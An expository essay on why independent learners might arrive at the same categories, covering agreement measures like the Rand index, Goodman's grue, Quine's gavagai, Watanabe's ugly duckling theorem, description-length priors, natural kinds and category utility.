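# Why independent minds might arrive at the same categories

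## What would it mean for two minds to have the same categories?

A category is a group of things that a learner treats as alike for some purpose. Dogs form a category for most people, and so do chairs, debts and Tuesdays. A mind needs categories to apply what it learned from one object to another. Philosophers have long disagreed about where categories come from. Some hold that minds discover kinds that already exist in the world, while others hold that people draw the lines to suit their own interests and could have drawn them elsewhere. Psychologists and anthropologists have since gathered evidence on how people in different places sort plants, animals and colours, and other researchers have studied how animals and artificial networks sort things.

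Learners with separate histories often sort things alike, sometimes after seeing only a few examples. Convergence means that independent learners, those who did not copy their categories from one another, end up with approximately the same ones. Whether, when and why this happens is an open question, partly because "the same" can mean several different things, and a claim of convergence can be true in one sense and false in another.

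### Six objects on a shelf

A teacup, a coffee mug, a beer stein, a cereal bowl, a vase and a flowerpot can be sorted into groups in 203 ways. There is one way to put them all in a single group, 31 ways to make two groups, 90 to make three, 65 to make four, 15 to make five and one to make six. With ten objects the total is 115,975. Two people who each picked one of the 203 sorts at random would match about once in 203 tries, so if people agree much more often than that, something other than chance must explain it.

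Suppose Ada groups the teacup, mug and stein because they have handles, and puts the bowl, vase and flowerpot in a second group. Ben groups only the teacup and mug, because people drink hot drinks from them, and puts the other four objects in another. Each of them has a concept, a mental representation that a learner uses to pick out a category and reason about its members. Ada's concept lets her sort the shelf and also expect that she can lift a full vessel by its handle without burning her fingers. A concept's extension is everything it applies to, so the extension of Ada's concept includes vessels with handles that she will never see.

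Now a third person holds up the teacup and calls it a "dax", an invented word. A thing presented with the name of its category is a labelled example. Ada may conclude that daxes are vessels with handles, and Ben that they are vessels for hot drinks. The teacup fits both conclusions, but they will disagree about a Japanese tea bowl, which has no handle. Ada and Ben also differ in their similarity spaces. A learner's similarity space is an arrangement of things in which those the learner finds more alike are closer together. In Ada's, the stein is beside the mug, while in Ben's it is farther away, near the vase.

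### Putting a number on agreement

The Rand index measures how well two sorts match, regardless of what the groups are called. It is the share of object pairs that both learners treat the same way, either putting the two objects together or keeping them apart. With six objects, there are 15 pairs to compare.

Ada and Ben both group the teacup with the mug, and both group the bowl, vase and flowerpot together, so they agree on four pairs that belong together. They also agree on six pairs that belong apart, because both separate the teacup and mug from the bowl, vase and flowerpot. They disagree on the other five pairs, which all include the stein, because Ada groups it with the teacup and mug while Ben groups it with the bowl, vase and flowerpot. They agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, so the index is 0.67.

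Ben could have scored two-thirds by chance. Suppose he picks two objects at random for his small group and leaves the other four together. There are 15 possible picks. In six of them, both objects come from the same one of Ada's groups, and he and Ada again agree on 10 pairs; in the other nine, they agree on 6. The average is 7.6 of the 15 pairs, or 0.51, and he scores 0.67 two times in five. The usual correction subtracts the chance average and rescales the result, so that 0 is the score expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Here that gives (0.667 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507), or about 0.32.

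The correction becomes much more important with more objects and more groups. Two people who each put 100 objects at random into 20 groups of five will agree on about 92% of the pairs, because almost every pair ends up apart in both sorts.

The corrected score depends on how "chance" is defined. The figure of 0.32 assumes that the blindfolded Ben still makes one group of two and one of four. If he could instead produce any of the 203 possible sorts with equal probability, the expected agreement would rise to 0.55 and the corrected score would drop to 0.26. Neither baseline is wrong, but a reported level of agreement is hard to interpret without knowing which one the researcher used.

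### Four meanings of "the same category"

The Rand index compares two learners' verdicts on objects they have already sorted. A stronger requirement is that they also agree about objects neither has met before. This kind of sameness is the easiest to test, but it doesn't show that the learners reach their verdicts in the same way. One child may decide whether a number is even by dividing it by two, and another by looking at the last digit. They will agree about every number, even though they think about it differently. In *Concepts*, Margolis and Laurence (2023) recount a related example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, about a chess-playing computer. It may make good sense to describe the computer as thinking that it should get its queen out early, although nothing in its program represents that thought.

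Two learners might instead have the same similarity relations. People can agree about which animals are birds without agreeing about which birds are alike. One person might think a penguin is more like an ostrich, since neither flies, while another thinks it is more like a puffin, since both dive for fish. If both then learn that penguins carry some parasite, they will make different guesses about which other birds carry it. Conversely, two people can arrange a set of vessels by width in the same order, with the same distances between them, and still draw the line between cups and bowls at different widths.

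Even when two minds agree closely on similarity judgments, the rest of their concepts may not match. In *Avoiding Conflict*, Kabbach and Herbelot (2021) built pairs of computer models that place each word in a space according to the contexts in which it occurs in a body of text. The two models in each pair learned from different bodies of text, so they stood in for two speakers with different experience. Kabbach and Herbelot kept the dimensions of each space that brought the model's similarity ratings for a list of word pairs closest to an existing set of ratings, rather than following the usual practice of keeping those that account for most of the variation in the data. This brought the models' ratings closer to the existing ones almost every time. But when they aligned the two whole spaces, the remaining mismatch did not reliably shrink as the ratings improved. Word-counting models are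 very different from people, and there are other ways to compare two spaces. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions about all of volunteers' concepts from their ratings of a few dozen pairs.

A third possibility is that the learners have the same internal representation, but whether they do depends on how we count representations. Margolis and Laurence (2007), in *The Ontology of Concepts*, discuss a case from the philosopher Georges Rey in which the same mental image of Paris can be used to think about Paris or about France. If one person uses the image for Paris and another uses it for France, only the second will say that a photograph of Lyon belongs in the category. These two people share a representation, despite their different verdicts, if we count representations by how they look, but not if we count them by what they are about. Margolis and Laurence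 point out that both ways of counting are legitimate, much as "bank" is one word by its sound and two by its meaning.

Finally, we may be able to translate one learner's categories into the other's. Suppose a third person, Cleo, sorts the shelf into three groups: the teacup and mug, the stein alone, and the bowl, vase and flowerpot. Cleo can recover Ada's sort exactly by merging the stein with the cups, and Ben's by merging it with the last group. Ada cannot recover Cleo's sort from her own, because she puts the stein and the mug in the same group. So translation can work in only one direction, and it can succeed between people whose verdicts differ.

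Translation can also be too easy, since anyone can pair Ada's two groups with Ben's two groups and call the list a dictionary. A useful translation must follow a rule that also works for objects outside the original set, as the rule for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit works for temperatures nobody has measured yet. Kabbach and Herbelot similarly criticize loose talk of "alignment" between speakers. They distinguish agreement from mere compatibility, and observe that if minimal overlap is enough, almost any two people count as understanding each other.

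### Are concepts shared by definition?

Some philosophers would object to the whole inquiry. They think two people who have the concept of a dog share a single concept, so it makes no sense to ask how similar their concepts are.

The view goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege. If Jill and Bob both believe that grass is green, there seems to be something that they both believe. Frege took this to be an abstract object, outside anyone's head, and his followers identify concepts with its parts. They also distinguish between concepts that have the same extension. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name the same man, but a person can accept that Orwell wrote *1984* and deny that Blair did, so there must be two ways of thinking about him. Frege argued that none of this could be in the mind, because mental representations are private and nobody can have another person's ideas, while communication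 needs meanings that people can share.

Margolis and Laurence answer that Frege confused types with tokens. When two people say "snow is white", they make two separate noises, but both noises are tokens of one sentence type. Two people's mental representations could likewise be tokens of one type. Frege also argued that nobody can directly compare two people's ideas to check that they match. Margolis and Laurence reply that successful communication requires speakers' ideas to match reliably, but doesn't require the speakers to know that they match. This seems right, but it shows only that private concepts could be shared. Whether they are shared is a factual question that no argument about types and tokens can settle.

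People in the dispute also use "concept" for different things. Some mean an abstract object, some a mental representation, and others an ability, such as the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. The two children with their different tests for even numbers come close to sharing a concept if concepts are abilities, but may well not share one if concepts are mental representations. One could propose a separate word for each of the three. Margolis and Laurence object that the same move would turn any real disagreement into a verbal one, including the disagreement about what makes an action good.

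In *Individualism and the mental*, Tyler Burge (1979) argues that sharing a concept takes more than being alike internally. He describes a patient who has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it, but also comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body, sensations and history of words heard and spoken, in a community where "arthritis" also covers various other rheumatoid ailments. There his remark about his thigh could be true. Burge concludes that the man in this second community does not have the concept of arthritis, because his word applies to a different set of ailments, even though nothing inside him has changed.

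These two patients would match on all four comparisons in the previous section. They would give the same verdicts, rank the same pains as similar and have the same images in mind, and translating between them would be trivial. If Burge is right, no test on an isolated learner can establish which concept that learner has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, a sympathetic account of his work, reports that few philosophers in the early 21st century denied the general view behind this argument, that the contents of most thoughts depend partly on things outside the thinker.

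The distinction Burge drew in 1993 between a concept and a person's conception of it saves the empirical question. Abath (2020) explains it in *Incomplete Understanding of Concepts and Knowing in Part What Something Is*. The concept of arthritis is tied to the conditions that make something a case of arthritis, whether or not anyone can state them. A person's conception is roughly what they could spell out about it, which may be incomplete or wrong. Doctor and patient have different conceptions of arthritis but share the concept, which is why the doctor can correct the patient instead of changing the subject.

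Kent Bach protested that he had no idea what understanding a concept could be, over and above having it. Christopher Peacocke, who follows Frege, tried to reduce the problem by setting undemanding conditions for saying that someone thinks of a thing as red: the person must be willing to use the word, know at least that it names a colour, and defer to other speakers about its use. Abath would drop the talk of incomplete understanding and say that the patient partly knows what arthritis is, since such knowledge comes in degrees.

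Whichever of these is best, conceptions belong to people's psychology, and researchers can compare them. A conception in Burge's sense is also close to what most psychologists mean by a concept. In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) build on his distinction to ask how much a concept is shared, rather than whether it is. They ask people for short definitions, use a language model to turn each definition into a point in a common space, and estimate how far apart the points for two randomly chosen people will be. A method like this captures only what people can put into words, so much of what Ada knows about handles may be left out.

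### How separate are the learners?

In Burge's example, a patient shares the concept of arthritis with his doctor because he defers to doctors. Deference is a real way to share a concept, but it provides no evidence that independent minds arrive at the same categories. Correcting for chance agreement does not solve this problem, because agreement through deference, like that of two pupils who copied from a third, is not due to chance.

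How independent two learners are therefore depends on what they still have in common. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, whom Kabbach and Herbelot quote, expects people to form similar concepts because they have similar bodies and brains, live in similar physical surroundings and coordinate closely with one another. Each of these factors could explain why their concepts agree, and comparing learners who have less in common rules out some of those explanations.

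If two children from different families in the same town have the same categories, the habits of one household cannot explain it. But the children share a language, which comes with thousands of ready-made categories. Peoples who have had no contact with one another do not share a language, but they all have human eyes, human hands and a need to eat. It is also hard to establish that they had no contact once traders and missionaries have passed through. Comparing people with pigeons rules out human brains and most human purposes as explanations. People and pigeons still have some common ancestry, though, and in the laboratory the experimenter who rewards the pigeon has usually chosen the category in advance.

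Learners would be most widely separated if they had different senses or designs, such as a person and a bat that finds insects by echo, or a person and an artificial network with no body. But a network can share a history with people despite its different design. If it learns from photographs that people took and labelled, its training data already contain human categories, so its agreement with people is less independent than a bat's would be, and more like that of a schoolchild who was taught those categories.

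## Why might two learners with the same evidence sort things differently?

Two pupils can sit through the same lessons, look at the same labelled photographs and still disagree about how to label the next one. The usual cause is inattention, but several philosophers and mathematicians have argued that even perfectly attentive learners could disagree, because evidence never settles how to sort things until the learner adds something to it. Researchers who study learning call this addition an inductive bias, though "bias" doesn't imply a fault here. The term covers whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation to another that fits the same data.

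### Green and grue

In the 1940s and 1950s, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented colour word, "grue", to make the best-known case that two learners with the same evidence might sort things differently. An object is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a chosen future date, say 1 January 2036, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Nothing has to change colour to be grue. A green emerald that a jeweller examined last year is grue and will stay both grue and green. An emerald that lies unexamined in the ground until 2040 is grue only if it has been blue all along.

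An object is grue if it is green and first examined before 2036, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green and, because it was examined before 2036, also grue. If these observations are a reason to believe that all emeralds are green, they are also a reason to believe that all emeralds are grue. But the two generalisations conflict over any emerald first examined after 2036, which should be green according to one and blue according to the other. So we cannot predict its colour from the observations and the rule "expect more of the same" unless we also know which kind of sameness counts.

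The forum post *The New Riddle of Induction* applies this to two learners. One speaks English, and the other speaks a language whose ordinary words include "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before the date and green otherwise). They have seen the same emeralds and follow the same rules of inference, but they make different predictions, and at most one can be right. If they sorted every emerald and sapphire examined so far, their Rand index would be a perfect 1, because the green stones are exactly the grue ones and the blue stones exactly the bleen ones.

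Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to dismiss the word, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words you start with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "grue if examined before 2036, and otherwise bleen".

The British philosopher Richard Swinburne proposed a different test. We can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but we can't tell whether a newly found stone is grue without knowing whether 2036 has arrived, so Swinburne would base predictions on green. This reason for favouring green depends on our eyes responding to it in the same way every year. Suppose a creature's colour vision will switch over in 2036, so that blue things then look to it as green things do now. It could tell at sight whether a new stone was grue, but would need to know the date to tell whether it was green.

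Other philosophers argue against grue by appealing to what would have happened in different circumstances. If nobody had examined the jeweller's emerald, it would still have been green, but it would not have been grue. A defender of grue can reply that it would still have been grue, and therefore blue. *Counterfactuals and Grue* distinguishes two versions of this reply and argues that both fail. Even if they do, nobody has ever observed what an examined emerald would have been like unexamined. A learner who rules out grue in this way relies on a belief about colours that goes beyond the emeralds she has seen.

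Goodman called predicates like "green" projectible, meaning that we can properly extend them from observed cases to new ones. In *Natural Kinds* (1969), the philosopher W. V. Quine defines two predicates as projectible when each thing that has both helps to confirm that everything with the first also has the second. He remarks that the term only names the problem. The number of emeralds we observe doesn't explain why "green" is projectible and "grue" is not.

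### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

Grue concerns things that nobody has examined yet, but in *Word and Object* (1960), Quine raised a difficulty about things in plain view. A linguist is visiting a people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts and a rabbit stage, which is a short stretch of a rabbit's life. Anyone who points at the rabbit points at all of these. If the linguist points at another rabbit and asks "gavagai?", the speaker will say yes whichever meaning is correct. So the linguist can't settle which things the word applies to by pointing or by asking yes-or-no questions.

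The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai. A speaker who means "rabbit" should say yes, and one who means "rabbit part" should say no. But the linguist has to ask in the local language, and the expression they translate as "is the same as" might mean "belongs to the same animal as". In that case, a speaker who means "rabbit part" will say yes too. Quine argued that a translator can keep any of the rival readings by adjusting the translation of other words.

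The grue speaker and the English speaker will discover their disagreement in 2036. Two people who differ over "gavagai" may never discover theirs, even though their concepts have different extensions, since one rabbit has many parts and stages. Quine concluded that there was no fact about which translation was right. That is harder to accept if you think concepts are mental representations, because something in the speaker's head might settle the meaning even if no outsider can find it out by pointing. Either way, the linguist needs some prior expectation about what people's words are likely to mean. Young children seem to have one, since they tend to take a new word as the name of a whole object.

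Quine extended the point from words to scientific theories. A hypothesis predicts something only in combination with other assumptions, for instance about how the instruments work. When a prediction fails, we learn that the hypothesis or one of the assumptions is false, but not which. Two scientists can therefore respond to the same failure differently, one by changing the hypothesis and the other by changing an assumption about the instruments. Quine inferred that two incompatible theories could both fit every possible observation. If he was right, even unlimited evidence would leave room for rival categories of things that nobody can see directly.

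The conclusion is stronger than the argument for it. Even if a theory can be repaired after each failure, the result may not be as good as its rival, and convincing examples of equally good rivals are hard to find. Suppose everything doubled in size last night, including rulers and bodies, and every other physical quantity changed to match. No measurement could detect the change. But many people would say that "everything doubled" and "nothing changed" describe the same situation in different words, in which case they aren't rival theories. A critic can also reject a repaired theory as contrived, but that judgement goes beyond the observations, since both theories fit them.

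### The ugly duckling theorem

Even a learner who ignores words and theories and just groups similar things together needs some bias to judge similarity. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe published a theorem implying that, without such a bias, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. He named it after the ugly duckling in Hans Christian Andersen's story.

Suppose every subset of *n* objects counts as a property, which an object has if it belongs to that subset. Each object is either in or out of a given subset, so there are 2^*n* properties. Two objects share a property when the subset contains both of them. Each of the other *n* − 2 objects can be in or out of such a subset, so the two objects share 2^(*n*−2) properties. This number depends only on *n*, so it is the same for every pair.

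With two swans and a duckling, *n* is 3 and there are eight subsets: the empty one, three with a single bird, three with two birds, and one with all three. The swans are together in two of these, their own pair and the full set. Each swan is also together with the duckling in two. The formula gives the same answer, since 2^(3−2) is 2. If we also count the properties that both birds lack, each pair gains another two, so every pair agrees on half of the eight. For the six vessels from the previous section there are 64 properties, and the teacup shares 16 with the mug and 16 with the flowerpot.

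"Being the first swan or the duckling" seems a less real property than "being white", but that depends on which words we start with. Suppose the first swan is on the left bank of a pond, and the second swan and the grey duckling are on the right. Call a bird "blick" if it is white and on the left, or grey and on the right. The first swan and the duckling are both blick, and the second swan is not. Someone who started with "blick" could define "white" as "blick if on the left bank, and not blick if on the right". Grue can be defended in the same way. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats grue and the ugly duckling as examples of one kind of relativity, which he traces to logic and language and covers with one general theorem.

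Blumson (2022), in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, sets out an argument with three assumptions. The first is that the number of predicates two things both satisfy is the same for any two things. The second is that this number is the number of properties they have in common. The third is that how much they resemble each other depends on that number. It follows that any two things resemble each other to the same degree, which Blumson calls absurd. Nobody believes this conclusion, so one of the assumptions must be wrong.

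One objection to the theorem is that the proof above counts a finite number of properties, while the world may contain infinitely many. But allowing infinitely many doesn't restore the differences we want. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin pointed out that a plum and a lawnmower both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, less than 10,001 kilograms, and so on without end, and that the list of their differences is just as long. Another objection is that only a small set of properties are genuine. Blumson argues against both objections and prefers to keep all the properties but give more weight to those that are more natural or important.

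Two learners who know the same facts about the birds will have different similarity spaces if they weight properties differently. If we give being white, the property that only the two swans share, a weight of 10 and every other property a weight of 1, the swans score 11 with each other and 2 with the duckling. If we give the 10 to "blick" instead, the first swan and the duckling score 11. Similarly, Medin and two colleagues noted that a zebra is more like a barber's pole than like a horse if stripes count for enough.

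A similar result applies when a learner tries to discover the right weights from labelled examples. Suppose a teacher says whether each of three of the six vessels is a dax, and the learner has to guess about the other three. If all eight possible ways of labelling those three are equally likely, any method of guessing will get 1.5 of them right on average, the same as tossing a coin. Cullen Schaffer and David Wolpert proved general versions of this in the 1990s, known as "no free lunch" theorems. Averaged over every possible way of labelling the things a learner has not seen, no method of learning beats any other. In the real world, labels tend to follow patterns, so the possible labellings are surely not all equally likely. But the learner can't work out which patterns to expect from the three labelled vessels unless it already considers some patterns more likely than others.

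### Familiar words, natural properties and short descriptions

Goodman's solution to the grue problem was that "green" is better entrenched. People have used "green", and other words for the same things, in many past predictions, while hardly anyone has predicted anything using "grue". Only how often people have used the words separates them, since every successful prediction about green emeralds before 2036 would also have succeeded with "grue". A new scientific term can inherit some entrenchment from older related terms, so the rule still allows some new categories.

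Entrenchment may well describe how a community of speakers keeps its members using the same categories. It can't explain why independent learners would agree, because their habits of prediction are separate. By Goodman's rule, a society that had always made its predictions with "grue" would be right to continue. The first learner who ever made a prediction couldn't have used the rule, because there was no past usage to consult. Goodman could accept much of this, since he thought that a system of categories is neither true nor false, although using the wrong one makes an inference invalid.

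The philosopher David Lewis looked for the answer in the properties of things themselves instead. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he accepted that there is a property for every class of things, however odd, but held that a small minority of properties are perfectly natural. These are the properties that physicists try to discover, such as mass and charge, and things that share them really resemble each other. Other properties are more or less natural depending on how complicated it is to define them in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Such a definition of green would be very long, but one of grue would be even longer, because it has to cover green, blue and the date of examination.

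If Lewis is right, there is a fact about which bird the first swan most resembles, and "blick" is a worse guide to it than "white". But learners won't necessarily discover that fact. A property can be perfectly natural without affecting how a particular mind sorts things. For most of history, electric charge had no effect on how people sorted stones. Lewis did connect naturalness with thought by holding that when a speaker's usage fits two meanings equally well, the speaker means the more natural one. On this view, two people who have applied "green" only to emeralds already examined both mean green by it. But this is a rule for interpreting people and doesn't determine what they will do, so someone who really expects blue emeralds in 2036 will go on expecting them.

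A learner might instead prefer whichever generalisation has the simplest description. The complexity of a rule can be measured precisely as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that carries it out in a chosen universal programming language, meaning one that can express any computation. "Green" has a shorter program than "grue" in a language with an instruction for detecting green, but "grue" may have the shorter program in a language with an instruction for detecting grue.

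Mathematicians have shown that the choice of language matters only up to a point. Suppose Ada and Ben use different universal languages. Ada can run any of Ben's programs if she first writes an interpreter, a program in her own language that carries out instructions written in his. The interpreter has a fixed length, whatever program she runs on it. So the shortest description of any rule in Ada's language is at most that much longer than the shortest in Ben's. The same holds in the other direction, with an interpreter written in Ben's language. Therefore some constant *c*, the length of the longer interpreter, satisfies

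|*K*_Ada(*x*) − *K*_Ben(*x*)| ≤ *c* for every rule *x*,

where *K* stands for the length of the shortest description. This is the invariance theorem. If two rules differ in length by more than 2*c* in Ada's language, Ben will agree about which is simpler. If they differ by less, he may not.

With few examples, the constant can matter more than the data. Suppose "green" takes 10 bits in Ada's language and "grue" takes 30, while in Ben's the lengths are reversed. Both halve a rule's probability for each extra bit, a standard way to favor simplicity. Ada then starts out believing that green is about a million (2^20) times as likely as grue, and Ben believes the reverse. No emerald they examine before 2036 changes these odds, because both rules predict that it will be green.

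Even after 2036, Ben may not favour the green rule straight away. If people misjudge the colour of one stone in ten, each new emerald that looks green makes the green rule nine times more likely relative to grue. Ben will need seven such emeralds to overcome the 20-bit difference in the rules' lengths. That difference is small, and if it were 1,000 bits, he would need 316 emeralds. Mathematicians can construct a universal language that makes any chosen rule as short as they like, so no fixed number of examples is enough for every pair of languages.

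Choosing the simplest language doesn't solve the problem, because we would need a language in which to measure the simplicity of languages. Lewis could suggest a language whose basic terms stand for the perfectly natural properties, but then the explanation would depend on those properties, and two learners would still need some reason to use that language. A preference for short descriptions could still explain much of the agreement between two learners who already have similar languages, perhaps because they have similar brains.

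### What the learner has to bring

These arguments prove that shared evidence cannot fully explain why learners agree about things they haven't yet seen, though they don't prove that separate learners will disagree. Many generalisations fit the evidence, and learners who agree have picked the same one, or nearly the same. Apart from luck, that can happen because they have the same inductive bias, because some properties are privileged and learners tend to pick up on them, or for both reasons. Learners have to pick up on privileged properties because, as the example of electric charge illustrates, a property has no influence on learners who don't respond to it.

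The biases don't have to match exactly. Ada and Ben will make the same predictions about emeralds as long as both rank green above grue, even if one is far more confident than the other. No known learner starts with the equal weighting of properties that Watanabe's theorem assumes. People, pigeons and artificial networks all treat some things as more alike than others from early on, so the open questions are where their biases come from and how much they overlap.

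A shared bias would produce agreement whether or not the bias was good. Two people who had both grown up expecting emeralds to be grue would agree about every stone until 2036, and after that they would both be wrong.

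## How could natural kinds lead learners to the same categories?

Learners who all expect emeralds to stay green may share that bias because they live in the same world, where that bias helps them. A natural kind is a grouping said to reflect the structure of the world and not only the interests of those who classify. Gold, water and tigers are the usual examples. If natural kinds exist, and learners do better when their categories match them, then learners who never met could end up with the same categories.

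### Sulphur and white things

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill worked out an early version of this idea in *A System of Logic* (1843). He accepted that people can make a class out of any difference between things, so the number of possible classes is unlimited. But the members of some classes have much more in common than the members of others. White things share only their whiteness and whatever follows from it. Samples of sulphur share so many properties that generations of chemists had not found them all, and nobody could have deduced the new ones from those already known. Mill called classes like sulphur "Kinds".

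Property clusters give some reason to expect agreement. A property cluster is a set of properties that regularly occur together, so that some of them predict the rest. Because sulphur has such a cluster, one chemist could pick it out by its yellow crystals and another by its melting point, and they would collect the same lumps. By contrast, a person can only find the class of white things by attending to colour. *Natural Kinds* (Khalidi, 2023) makes the same contrast using Goodman's idea of projectibility. If something is beryllium, we can infer that it melts at 1560 K, but if all we know is that it has a mass of one kilogram, we can infer almost nothing else about it, since it may be a laptop or a pineapple.

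Mill had less to say about why the properties go together. He thought that the most basic properties occur together without any common cause. He even refused to count a class as a Kind if all its distinctive properties could follow from one of them. This makes the clusters look like coincidences, and it is hard to see why a learner should expect the next sample to have the same properties.

The American philosopher Richard Boyd argued in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991) that many natural kinds consist of a cluster of properties and the causal mechanisms that make them occur together. He called these clusters "homeostatic", by analogy with the way a body keeps its temperature steady. For example, tigers interbreed, and the exchange of genes helps keep their stripes, teeth and hunting habits together. The mechanisms sometimes fail, so a tiger can lack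 one of the usual properties and still be a tiger.

Boyd was answering Ian Hacking, who had argued that when a category has no strict definition, people rather than nature decide what belongs in it. Boyd replied that people can decide what to call a tiger but not which properties go with being one. He found the underlying problem in John Locke, who held that people put together their own definitions of substances, while the hidden structure of matter determines how substances behave. If those definitions were arbitrary, we would have no reason to think that the next thing we call "gold" has the same hidden structure as the last, and so no reason to predict that it will behave the same way. Reliable predictions therefore require categories that fit the causes of how things behave.

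How closely a category has to fit the world depends on what it is for. Boyd thought that the definition of "gene" should depend very little on convention, and the definition of "fish fork" almost entirely on it. Being legally married in New York State is in between. It involves consent, which helps explain how people behave, but also conventional rules about who may conduct the ceremony. If Boyd is right, independent learners should agree more about genes than about fish forks.

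### How a mind comes to fit the clusters

A cluster of properties doesn't influence learners who don't respond to it, so the natural-kinds explanation also needs an account of how minds become sensitive to the right properties.

Quine began with animal learning. If an experimenter rewards an animal for responding to a red circle, it will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. The reward can't have taught the animal that the ellipse is more like the circle, so the animal must already have had some standard of similarity. Quine suggested that where such a standard leads to successful predictions, it is presumably a product of natural selection, because creatures that expected the wrong things tended to die before they had offspring.

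Natural selection favours survival, though, and animals can survive without accurate categories. A frog that snaps at every small dark moving thing will catch enough flies, even if it also catches some pellets a biologist has thrown. And if people inherited their standards of similarity from common ancestors, they could agree even if those standards didn't fit any cluster.

Quine thought that learners' inborn standards of similarity change as they grow up, and that scientists eventually replace them with standards based on theory. By ordinary standards, a marsupial mouse is more like a house mouse than like a kangaroo, but zoologists group it with the kangaroo because of its ancestry. Two people who have never studied zoology may well classify the marsupial mouse the same way, and so will two zoologists, but the two pairs will classify it differently.

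Psychologists had found that people are bad at judging whether two isolated traits go together, and that they generalise too quickly from small samples. In *Inductive Inference and Its Natural Ground* (1993), Hilary Kornblith argued that these habits serve people better in a world of natural kinds than in a laboratory. People notice a pattern much more easily when many properties go together, as they do in natural kinds. And if all samples of a metal have the same melting point, one sample is enough to find out what it is. One sample is enough only for properties that are constant within the kind. One dog is enough to learn that dogs have lungs, but not how much dogs weigh, so the learner needs some idea of which properties vary. The same habits can also lead people to see clusters that aren't there, as physicians did when they sorted their patients by the four humours.

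Ruth Millikan, in *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000), explained how people can share a category without recognising its members in the same way. She treats the concept of a real kind as, in large part, an ability to recognise that kind under different conditions in order to use what one has already learned about it. A sighted person may recognise dogs by their shape, and a blind person by their bark and the feel of their fur. None of these signs defines a dog, but both people learn about the same animals because the signs belong to one cluster.

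If the signs belong to different clusters, the two people will form different categories without noticing. "Jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look much alike when carved but differ in their chemistry. A carver who goes by appearance puts them in one category, while a chemist puts them in two.

### Predicting features from categories

These accounts suggest an argument for convergence. Properties come in clusters, and each learner can detect some of the properties in a cluster. A learner that groups things by cluster benefits because it can use the properties it detects to predict the others. Learners will therefore settle on the same clusters, even if they detect different properties.

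Psychologists have a measure of the gain, called category utility, which James Corter and Mark Gluck developed. It is the improvement in guessing an object's features that comes from knowing its category. A common version is

CU = (1/*K*) Σ_*k* P(*C_k*) [Σ_*i* Σ_*j* P(*A_i* = *v_ij* | *C_k*)² − Σ_*i* Σ_*j* P(*A_i* = *v_ij*)²],

where *K* is the number of categories, *C_k* is one of them, *A_i* is a feature and *v_ij* is one of its possible values. The squares come from a simple way of guessing. If you guess each value as often as it occurs, you will guess a value with probability *p* that often, and be right *p* of those times, which gives *p*².

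For example, four objects might each have three features, all either 1 or 0. Two of the objects are 111 and form one category, and the other two are 000 and form a second. Without knowing an object's category, you will guess each feature correctly half the time, or 1.5 of the three on average. If you know the category, you will get all three right. The gain is 1.5, and dividing by the two categories gives a score of 0.75.

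If each category instead has one 111 and one 000, knowing the category doesn't help you guess the features, and the score is 0. Putting each object in its own category lets you guess all three features, just as the matching pairs do, but dividing by four categories instead of two lowers the score to 0.375. Without that division, the two sortings would score the same. Sorting into matching pairs scores highest of the 15 ways to sort four objects.

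Suppose the objects have six features, so that two are 111111 and two are 000000. Ada can detect only the first three features and Ben only the last three. For each of them, sorting the objects into matching pairs still scores 0.75, and every other way of sorting them scores less. Ada and Ben will therefore choose the same categories even though they detect none of the same features, which is a simple case of Millikan's point about the dogs.

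The result depends on the clustering. In a set of eight objects, one for each combination of three features, no feature predicts any other, and sorting by any single feature scores 0.25. If Ada can detect only the first feature and Ben only the third, they will sort the objects differently without either making a mistake.

Learners' goals also affect which categories are useful to them. Category utility gives every feature equal weight, which is a choice like the choice of weights in the ugly duckling theorem. A learner who needs to predict only one feature has no reason to care about the other two, and may do better with a category that ignores the cluster. For example, a person packing for a flood groups the passport with the cat because both need to be saved.

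### Rational analyses of categorisation

The psychologist John Anderson gave a more complete version of the argument in 1991. In his method, rational analysis, the researcher assumes that evolution has made the mind good at some task. The researcher then specifies the task, the environment and the mind's limits, works out the best solution, and predicts that people will do something equivalent. If this prediction is right, any two learners with the same task, environment and limits should have equivalent categories.

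Anderson assumed that people try to keep their errors in predicting features small, and that they keep only one set of categories in mind, which they revise after each new object. He also assumed that the world is divided into separate groups of objects, and that within each group the features vary independently. Because this last assumption is the natural-kinds view in mathematical form, his analysis shows what a good learner would do if the view were true, but it can't be evidence for the view.

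*A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026) changes two of Anderson's assumptions. It assumes that categories form a hierarchy, like spaniels within dogs within animals, rather than a flat set of separate groups. It also assumes that people look for the categories that have the greatest mutual information with objects' features. Mutual information measures how much learning an object's category reduces uncertainty about its features. In the example with two 111s and two 000s, sorting the objects into matching pairs removes one bit of uncertainty, and sorting them into mixed pairs removes none.

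Because natural kinds form a hierarchy, two learners who seem to disagree can still have the same categories. One may usually speak of dogs and the other of spaniels, but both can have the same tree, with spaniels under dogs. In a flat system, each would have to choose between "dog" and "spaniel", and learners who chose differently would have different categories.

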